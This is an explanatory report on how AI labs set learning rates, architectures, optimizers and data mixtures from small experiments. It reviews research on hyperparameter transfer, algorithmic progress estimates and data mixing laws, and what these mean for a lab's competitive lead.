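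This comparison favors Step Law, because the test used the architecture, data and learning-rate schedule that Li and colleagues used to fit it. Their schedule, for instance, ends at a very low fixed rate, while many labs end at a tenth of the peak. Li and colleagues found that ending at a tenth makes a lower peak rate look best. DeepSeek's formula may therefore have suited DeepSeek's own models better than this test suggests.

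Step Law was also less accurate outside its original setting. When Li and colleagues added Chinese text or raised the share of code to 57%, the hyperparameters it predicted gave a loss within 0.25% of the best. For mixture-of-experts models the loss was within 0.5% of the best, a gap that could waste up to 13% of the compute on the same illustrative curve.

### Where transfer fails

The original muP theory covers changes in width. A final run usually differs from its proxies in other ways too, and researchers have found that each of these differences can shift the best learning rate.

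One is depth. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a model with more layers adds more terms. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate shifted with depth under both the standard parameterization and muP. Their fix, CompleteP, divides each layer's output by the ratio of the model's depth to the base model's, and adjusts several other settings to match. Under CompleteP, the best learning rate did not shift with depth. Compared with muP, CompleteP saved 12% of the compute for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the best ratio of width to depth, and 34% for one with 179 layers.

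Dey and colleagues also tried dividing by the square root of the number of layers, which didn't work. It did work for Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues in the Apple study *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). Their models included an extra normalization step in the attention mechanism, but removing it didn't make the method fail. So it is unclear which details matter for transfer across depth.

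The best learning rate also depends on batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it rises with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the rate. The small models in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) fit this rule. Their best rate was about 1.5 with a batch of 64, from which the rule predicts 0.53 for a batch of 8, and the measured best was between 0.5 and 0.7. The shift was the same at both widths tested, so a lab can measure it on a small model.

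Training length is a harder problem, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls it one of the major challenges for transfer. In the Apple experiments, training κ times as long with the same batch size lowered the best learning rate by a factor of about the square root of κ. Yang and colleagues had assumed that a rate chosen from runs of 4 and 16 billion tokens would suit a run of 300 billion. If the square-root rule applied to their GPT-3 model, its learning rate was more than four times too high. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose using the extra data to enlarge each batch while keeping the number of updates the same. The best rate then barely changed, although they expect this to stop holding for very large batches.

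Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, affects the explanation of muP. In the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights becomes proportional to √(ηλ). If the width grows 16-fold, muP divides η by 16, so relative updates become a quarter as large unless λ changes. Under muP's theory, relative updates should shrink this way, and Yang and colleagues advised leaving λ unchanged.

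Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the reduction is right only early in training, when a relative update of a given size changes a wide layer's output more than a narrow layer's, as muP assumes. In their language models this difference soon disappeared, so wide and narrow models needed relative updates of the same size. Multiplying λ by 16 achieves this, since it keeps ηλ constant. Learning rates transferred well to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens with this change, and poorly without it. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mostly acts as a gentler start to training, and they could get most of its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of a run.

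The original rules also didn't cover the experts in mixture-of-experts models or the router that chooses among them. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives rules for both and finds that learning rates then transfer across width, with a slight upward drift. A simpler scheme, which applies the original rules to each expert but not to the router, also worked, though it has no theoretical justification. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports that transfer held with two ways of combining the experts' outputs.

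### Tests on larger models

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two methods on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. They derived the formula by fitting a power law to models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters. For muP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy and applied the newer rules for depth, weight decay and training length. The models with the fitted learning rate did better at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 42.2% for its muP counterpart. On a similar exam in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

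Zhou and colleagues also looked for the instability that muP is meant to prevent. It didn't appear in their standard models, but it did when they removed a normalization step that many recent models include in the attention mechanism. Better architectures may therefore have made muP less necessary. But the muP recipe that Zhou and colleagues used combined several rules, any of which could have caused the weaker results. They write that they kept weight decay proportional to the learning rate. If they also did this as the width grew, they did the opposite of what Kosson and colleagues found to work.

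The Korean company Kakao combined the two methods to train a much larger model, using muP to adjust hyperparameters for the model's size and a fitted formula to adjust them for the length of training. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a mixture-of-experts with 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token, trained on 10 trillion tokens.

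To check muP, they scaled a small model up to eight times its width, from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters, increasing the number of experts at the same time. The best learning rate stayed the same, though each model trained on only 1.3 billion tokens. They then trained a proxy a quarter as wide as the final model on about 500 billion tokens, in five runs. From these runs they estimated the best learning rate at every 10 billion tokens and extrapolated the trend to 10 trillion, which gave a rate of 0.000385. The five proxy runs together took about 1% as much compute as the final run. A formula for both size and data would have required repeating the search at two larger model sizes, which would have added almost four times the compute of the proxy runs.

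The final run had no loss spikes, and the model scored well for the compute it used. Kim and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the predicted learning rate was effective, but it is weaker evidence that the rate was close to the best. A rate that is too low also gives a smooth loss curve, and good scores could come from the data or the architecture. The trend line fitted well, but it covered only 255 to 502 billion tokens, and they extended it about 20-fold. They also tested several learning rates on a model twice as wide as a smaller proxy, but only up to 100 billion tokens. They acknowledge that testing other rates at full scale would be too expensive. Transfer at the largest scales therefore works well enough to produce good models, but nobody knows how much compute the remaining errors waste.

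### How much a lab can keep to itself

The scaling rules are mostly public. OpenAI staff helped write the 2022 muP paper, which came with free software. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented models that use versions of muP, and they find signs of similar methods at the big companies. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the muP paper. Labs also correct each other's work in public. The Apple team found an error in one of CompleteP's rules, and Dey and colleagues have since corrected their published table and code.

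The fitted numbers are harder to share, because they depend on how a lab trains. Doubling the data raises the best learning rate by 24% under Li and colleagues' Step Law but lowers it by 22% under the formula from Zhou and colleagues. Li and colleagues let the batch grow with the data, while Zhou and colleagues fixed it at 4 million tokens. By the square-root rule for batch size, this difference explains a little under half of the gap between the two exponents. Differences in schedule and architecture may explain the rest. A lab that borrowed the wrong formula could change its learning rate in the wrong direction.

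Even so, private numbers like these probably don't give a lab much of a lead, because a competitor can measure its own. The GPT-3 search used 7% as much compute as the final run, and Kakao's proxy runs used about 1%. Even the Step Law study, which tested far more settings than one lab would need, used only about a quarter as many GPU-hours as pretraining Reflection's Beam. A small lab can also use smaller proxies, so tuning doesn't have to take a larger share of its budget.

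The benefits of tuning are also limited. Li and colleagues found that the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so a lab that is already close to them gains little by getting closer. More elaborate tuning can bring further gains, but they may shrink with scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 kinds of components in a 50-million-parameter model. With one shared set of settings, the model had to train 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss. When they transferred the separate settings to a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the speed-up was only 27%. Zhou and colleagues saw no significant gain from tuning separate learning rates for four parts of their models.

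A lab may also have to repeat some of this work when it changes its methods. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) introduces a new optimizer. When the researchers moved to a deeper model, existing rules gave them nearly the best settings for two established optimizers, but they had to tune the new one by hand. This difference makes it hard to compare new optimizers fairly with old ones, and it gives labs a reason to stay with methods they have already tuned.

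## Architecture and optimizers: which gains hold at larger scale and add up

Besides tuning a given method, a lab can change the method itself by altering the architecture (the arrangement of the model's parts) or replacing the optimizer. A lab that keeps finding such improvements builds up an advantage only if they still work in large runs and their gains multiply when combined. Estimates based on published models suggest that this kind of progress has been very fast, but experiments on individual changes have found much smaller gains.

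### Estimating progress from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and perplexity on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law with the date as an extra input:

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−at) + (B / D^β) · e^(−bt)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are fitted constants. A year of progress lowers the loss as much as a fixed percentage increase in model size and data would. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add. If progress doubled effective model size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, it would double effective compute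 every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 1.8- to 6.3-fold reduction each year. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but they warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain close to that large.

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, but the labs with the best methods often have the most compute too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. In a review of such estimates published by Epoch AI, a researcher who also worked on the 2024 study calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."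 The method also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and it gives an improvement the same value at every scale.

Later estimates haven't settled the matter. Those in the review range from 1.1x to 300x a year, including error bars. The reviewer's own guess is about 10x a year, counting post-training.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, points out that this would amount to a factor of 16,000 over seven years, and suggests that Amodei may be counting some progress twice. For example, when a lab buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it uses might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers get the share back to 60%, the lab could call this a gain of 1.5 times, but it has only recovered what it lost by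 expanding. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, improvements to the core training method since 2018 total about 10 times, or 30% a year. This is a rough guess by someone with no experience of training language models.

### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested individual improvements. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in which each token can draw directly on earlier tokens. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, tried at least three learning rates, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose this loss because every version could reach it, but it is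 a low standard, equal to a perplexity of about 200.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
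| A simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

They then put back the old activation function, normalization, position method and schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The same four changes explain this shortfall, because the remaining step, from the LSTM to the older Transformer, contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures.

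Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, removing a component from a modern model can hurt it more than lacking that component hurt an old one.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from scaling laws fitted to many runs, but when the researchers compared individual training curves instead, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

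### Twenty improvements of 5%

Suppose a lab finds twenty changes that each give a gain of 1.05 when tested alone. If the gains multiply, the total is 1.05^20, or about 2.65. The table shows what would happen if the changes interacted as strongly as those in the MIT experiments. It uses logarithms so that gains that multiply can be added.

| Basis | Share of the predicted log gain that remains | Total from twenty changes |
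|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 100% | 2.65 |
| Four changes, individual training curves (2.7 instead of 3.55) | 78% | 2.15 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer (7.9 instead of 21.7) | 67% | 1.93 |
| Four changes, fitted scaling laws (1.33 instead of 3.55) | 23% | 1.25 |

These are illustrations, since a few architectural changes in a tiny model are weak evidence about twenty smaller changes in a large one. But they show that twenty real improvements could give a lab a total gain of anything from a quarter to more than double.

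A lab can avoid this error by testing each change on top of all the changes it has already accepted. The measured gains then multiply by definition, because each test starts from the result of the last one. This is slower, because twenty changes take twenty rounds of experiments instead of one. Reflection compromises by bundling accepted changes into a new baseline from time to time.

Gains of 5% are also hard to detect, and Reflection's engineers treated anything that small as noise. A lab that accepts every change that appears to give a 5% gain will accept some that do nothing.

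### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, to see how each improved with compute. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9. The loss above that floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore removes 14% of this excess loss for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer.

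A small difference in scaling exponents leads to a very large difference in required compute at scale. At 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needs roughly six to eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach the same loss. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The researchers extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023, and estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

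The other improvement that grew with scale was a better balance between model size and data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla work showed that they should increase model size and data at about the same rate. The two rules diverge as compute grows, so following the old one wastes more. The MIT team's formula, derived from the two published scaling laws, gives a gain of almost exactly 1 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

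These two changes, multiplied by a factor of 2.6 for everything else, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. They account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 22,000-fold, which is about 6.5 times as large. Better data, which the experiments didn't test, could explain some of the difference.

The 88% may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

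The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

If this account is right, measured efficiency can keep rising long after the discovery that made it possible. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute but no new methods. The models' efficiency rises about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Historical trends may therefore overstate how much labs learn from one run to the next. For example, Ho and Whitfill assumed that efficiency tripled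 every year when they estimated the returns to research. If much of that growth came from scaling up an old discovery, the returns to new research were lower than they estimated.

### Architecture changes that don't transfer

The Transformer is an unusual success among architecture changes. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to it in a single codebase, using a model with about 220 million parameters, and found that most didn't help. The paper suggests that many of the changes may depend on details of the software or task they were developed for.

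Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, they tested 19 changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unchanged model three times with different random seeds to see how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance. Six changes raised the score by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by that much, and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the improvements passed a stricter test that allowed for the number of comparisons. Softpick added 0.9 percentage points to the baseline score of 48.3%. HybridNorm added 0.7 points, but when the team used it in a model with 3 billion parameters, training diverged in all three attempts.

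Nine changes did train successfully at 3 billion parameters, and each one's effect, good or bad, was in the same direction as in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. But different changes helped most at the two sizes. Small runs were therefore better for predicting whether a change would help than how much it would help.

Some combinations also did worse than their parts. A change that normalizes two inputs to the attention mechanism added 0.5 points, and one that teaches the model to ignore distracting tokens added 0.4. Together they added only 0.2. These differences are close in size to random variation, so they are only suggestive.

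Zhao and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every change, which may have disadvantaged changes that need different settings. Their results also show that judging changes by loss alone can be misleading. Replacing a standard step in the attention mechanism with a simpler function raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 points.

### Optimizers: the effect of fair tuning

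Inventors of new optimizers often report that their methods train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this advantage came from comparing the new methods with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3's training recipe. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

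Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and each of ten alternatives separately. For the smaller models, they adjusted one hyperparameter at a time until no further change helped. They measured each speedup like a compute-equivalent gain, but in training data instead of compute.

The fastest optimizers, including Muon, trained models at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. They adjust each matrix of weights as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts each weight separately. These optimizers' speedup fell to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and their scores on other tests were no better than AdamW's. A fitted scaling law predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

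Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage has to shrink. They worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with model size, as muP does for Adam, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard parameterization, the speedup quickly vanished as the models grew. A real gain can therefore seem to work only in small models if the lab doesn't adjust the settings correctly.

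The two studies are hard to reconcile. For their largest models, Wen and colleagues predicted the best hyperparameters with a fitted formula, and they checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, they underestimated Muon. They also trained on up to eight times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, while Qiu and colleagues focused on compute-optimal training. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites another benchmark in which Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW. The developers of Kimi K2 used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters, which shows that Muon works at large scale but not how much better it is than AdamW.

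The best optimizer may also depend on how many chips a lab has. A separate benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement. Semenov's team appears to have used one to eight GPUs for most of its experiments, and its most thorough tests used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer. Wen's team needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to keep its 128 chips busy. A small lab's careful experiments may therefore identify the best optimizer for that lab but not for a larger one.

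### Reinforcement learning: speed and ceiling

In pretraining, researchers usually ask how much compute a change saves. In reinforcement learning, scores level off, so a change can also affect how high they get. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two effects by fitting this curve to each training run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

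R is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, B sets how steeply R rises, and M is the compute needed for half of the total gain.

Suppose two methods both start at zero with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and M = 1, and the other has a ceiling of 0.6 and M = 2. At C = 1 the first method leads by 0.25 to 0.20. They are level at C = 4, and at C = 10 the second leads by 0.50 to 0.45. A lab that compared them only at C = 1 would choose the first method, which does worse at any C above 4. The second method's compute-equivalent gain also has no fixed value, because no amount of compute would get the first method to 0.55.

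Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments mostly on mathematics problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Changing the formula that turns scores into weight updates raised the model's performance ceiling. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. Most other choices, such as how to average the loss or normalize the scores, mainly affected how fast the model improved.

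They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then removed them one at a time. This time, removing most of them, including the 32-bit arithmetic and the new update formula, barely changed the ceiling. Other parts of the recipe had probably already solved some of the same problems. A lab that tested such changes separately on a basic recipe could therefore find several large gains that together add little more than one of them alone. But a redundant change can still help elsewhere, as the 32-bit arithmetic did when they trained a larger mixture-of-experts model.

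The curves predicted the rest of a run well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of ScaleRL's longest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. But this kind of testing takes a lot of compute. Each run with one component removed took 16,000 GPU-hours, and the whole study took more than 400,000. That total is more than SmolLM3's main training run used, though the two projects ran on different chips.

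### Can small runs find large gains?

Researchers disagree about how much compute a lab needs to discover important improvements. Those who think small runs are enough point out that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text) all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP. Beam's pretraining used about 300,000 times as much. The Transformer's full value became clear only at much larger scales, but small experiments were enough to show it was worth pursuing.

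The opposing argument is that small runs hide some gains and exaggerate others. At 10^19 FLOP, switching to the Chinchilla balance would have made almost no difference. Epoch AI adds that reasoning training might have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. It also quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

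Defenders of small experiments reply that a gain can vary with scale, as long as researchers can predict how it changes. The MIT study supports them here. Its final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type released in 2017, which was enough to show that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute.

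But predicting how one recipe will scale is easier than deciding which of two similar recipes will be better. The Transformer is also a biased example, because the largest improvements are the easiest to notice. An experiment that a leading lab considers small may use hundreds of GPUs, more than most academic researchers can get.

The size of the gain explains much of the disagreement. An improvement by a factor of six at 10^15 FLOP is easy to detect. But in models of about a billion parameters, one careful study found that Muon's advantage over AdamW was a factor of 1.1, and another found 1.4. Most improvements that labs find are probably closer in size to Muon's than to the Transformer's. To find out which are worth keeping, a lab needs thorough tuning and runs fairly close in size to the final one.

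### What this means for labs with more compute

Labs with more compute can run trials large enough to catch failures like HybridNorm's. They also benefit more from ideas that everyone already knows. By the MIT team's fits, a lab with ten times its rival's compute would have 14% less excess loss if both used LSTMs and 19% less if both used Transformers.

Forethought argues that more compute also makes scale-dependent improvements easier to discover. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM in a very large run, so researchers would need less skill to recognize its value. But a competitor that later acquired as many chips would find these improvements just as easy to discover. This part of a large lab's lead comes from its hardware rather than from what it learned in earlier runs, and would last only as long as the hardware lead did.

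## Data mixture: choosing training data from small experiments

A main choice in improving training data is how much of each kind of text to include. Seventeen sources, with proportions set in steps of 5 percentage points, can be combined in more than seven billion ways, and testing one mixture at full size takes a complete training run. Labs therefore test mixtures on small models. The results help with later runs only if a mixture that suits a small model also suits a large one, and if it still works when the data or the model's purpose changes.

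### Predicting good mixtures from tiny models

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) set out a simple procedure that several later methods built on. Its experiments used 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, Wikipedia articles and computer code.

They began by drawing 512 random mixtures, based on how much text each source contained but varied enough to include extreme cases. They trained a separate 1-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of each mixture and measured its loss on web text. They then fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the loss from the proportions. The most accurate version combined many small decision trees. It could score a million new mixtures in less than ten seconds, so searching for a good one took almost no compute. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss, which made the result less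 sensitive to errors in any single prediction. Finally, they used this average to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

That model did best among 64 models of the same size trained on different mixtures. The regression also put the large models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). The choice of mixture mattered a lot for some skills and little for others, with a gap between the worst and best models of 14.6 percentage points on one test and 1.5 on another. Ordinary web pages were more closely linked to good test scores than Wikipedia, which developers had long favored for its quality.

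The procedure assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at every model size and training length. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes this as the implicit assumption behind all methods that tune a mixture on a small model and copy it to a large one.

The assumption may not hold for models as small as 1 million parameters. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The rank correlation was about 0.89 or higher for models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for models with 1 million. The paper also examined the published RegMix code and found that its "1 million" models had closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues had reported that their 512 small runs used 2% as much compute as one large run. If the small models were 15 times as big, the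 figure was closer to 30%.

### Mixing laws

A data mixing law replaces the decision trees with a formula. The best-known one comes from Ye and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues use a simplified version:

L = c + e^(t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₘpₘ)

L is the loss on some test, p₁ to pₘ are the proportions of the m sources, and c and the t values are fitted constants. A source with a low t reduces the loss. Suppose the test is code, c is 1, and the only sources are web pages (t = 0.7) and code (t = −0.7). The formula gives a loss of 2.75 with 10% code, 2.52 with 20% and 2.32 with 30%. Each extra ten points of code removes 13% of the remaining loss above c, so each addition helps less than the one before. Fitting one formula per test and adding up the predicted losses shows the point beyond which more code raises the loss on other tests by more than it lowers the loss on this one.

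The formula needs fewer runs than a flexible regression because it fixes the shape of the curve in advance. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on web text divided into 24 topics. The formula was the most accurate method once they had at least 75 small runs, while the decision trees needed more than 118 to fit well. They recommend three runs per source, plus three more overall. Some earlier researchers had expected the number of runs to grow with the square of the number of sources, which would have meant far more runs for a mixture of dozens of sources.

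The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice. The predictions contain errors, and an exact search tends to find mixtures whose predicted loss is too low. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty for straying far from the sources' natural proportions.

### How often small models pick the better data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public test of whether small models can be used to choose between datasets. Most of the team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that makes the open Olmo models. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, which differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. The largest models had about 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

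The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Ranking the datasets by the test scores of models with 150 million parameters picked the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these smaller runs used about 2% of the compute of a run at the target size. The accuracy of these picks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

They also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating, but none did better than ranking the datasets at one model size with the same compute. In principle extrapolation should work better, because one dataset can be worse than another for small models and better for large ones, and a ranking at one size can't show that.

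Measuring small models' performance more sensitively improved predictions more than using a more elaborate forecasting method. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so their scores barely distinguish one dataset from another. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. This let them predict which of two datasets was better more than 80% of the time on five well-known tests, including two programming tests, using 0.01% of the target model's training compute. On two mathematics tests, predictions stayed close to chance.

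Most of the mistakes are probably between datasets of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. But a lab that refines its data through many small changes is mostly choosing between similar datasets, so 80% may be too high for that kind of work. The target models were also far smaller than Beam, and only about eight times the size of the 150-million-parameter models used to predict their results.

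The learning rate can also change how datasets rank. Data teams usually compare datasets at one fixed learning rate, and other engineers then tune the final run to suit the chosen dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can pick the wrong dataset. At one learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model did better with the web dataset DCLM than with a version with more near-duplicates removed, but the result reversed at a slightly higher rate.

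Their solution is to train the small models at a learning rate far below the usual one, which allows better comparisons between datasets even though the models themselves are poor. When each update is tiny, the result depends mostly on whether the training text moves the model in the same direction as the test text would. Larger updates introduce other effects that can outweigh this. At very low rates, the small models' ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset.

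### Reusing an old mixture

Developers rarely finish collecting data before they choose a mixture. While building three generations of Olmo models, the Allen Institute kept adding, removing, cleaning and subdividing data sources. Each change could shift the best proportions for everything else. *Olmix*, which the institute developed for Olmo 3, tests whether the old mixture is still useful after such a change. It is the most direct public test of whether knowledge about mixtures carries over from one stage of development to the next.

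The method keeps unchanged sources in their existing proportions and treats them as a single block. Suppose a lab has three sources in a mixture of 25%, 25% and 50%, and then adds a fourth. The lab needs to find only the balance between the old block and the new source, rather than all four proportions. If the best balance in small runs is 40% old and 60% new, the full mixture becomes 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

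Chen and colleagues simulated a development process that began with 24 web topics. They added 15 programming languages and then six other sources, including scientific papers. They reformatted one source, removed another, and split a collection of scientific documents by topic, which brought the total to 64. The table shows how many small runs each strategy used over the whole process, and how much better the final 1-billion-parameter model did than one trained on the sources in their natural proportions.

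| Strategy | Small runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Start again after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Start again every time, on a smaller budget | 216–272 | 10.8% |
| Combine usable old runs with new ones | 268 | 11.4% |
| Keep the old proportions for unchanged sources | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most old proportions, but recalculate where sources overlap | 272 | 12.0% |

Keeping the old proportions gave 95% of the full improvement with 74% fewer runs. It also worked slightly better than reusing the old experimental results directly, possibly because a lab can't reuse a run that included a source that has since been removed or rewritten.

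Reuse works less well when new data serves the same purpose as old data. For example, web pages about software development are less valuable once a lab has a large collection of code, so the last strategy in the table recalculates their share when code is added. Reuse also becomes less accurate when the new sources should make up a large share of the mixture, since that changes the best balance among the old ones.

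This knowledge saves work but is unlikely to stop a competitor from catching up. A rival would find it harder to get the 64 sources than to work out how to mix them. If it obtained them all at once, it would not need to repeat every stage. By Chen and colleagues' rule, it would need about 195 small runs to find a mixture from scratch, slightly fewer than the reuse strategy took over the whole process. Each run trained a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, so even all 832 would take only about 0.2% of the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the larger Olmo 3, on a trillion tokens.

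### When a good mixture stops being good

A mixture that worked for one generation of models can be wrong for the next, even if the sources haven't changed. One reason is that skills improve at different rates as models grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) trained three sizes of model on a fixed mixture of mathematics and factual text. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on factual text 4.3 times as much. Extra capacity therefore went disproportionately to learning facts. As models grew, the best mixture contained more factual text and less mathematics and code.

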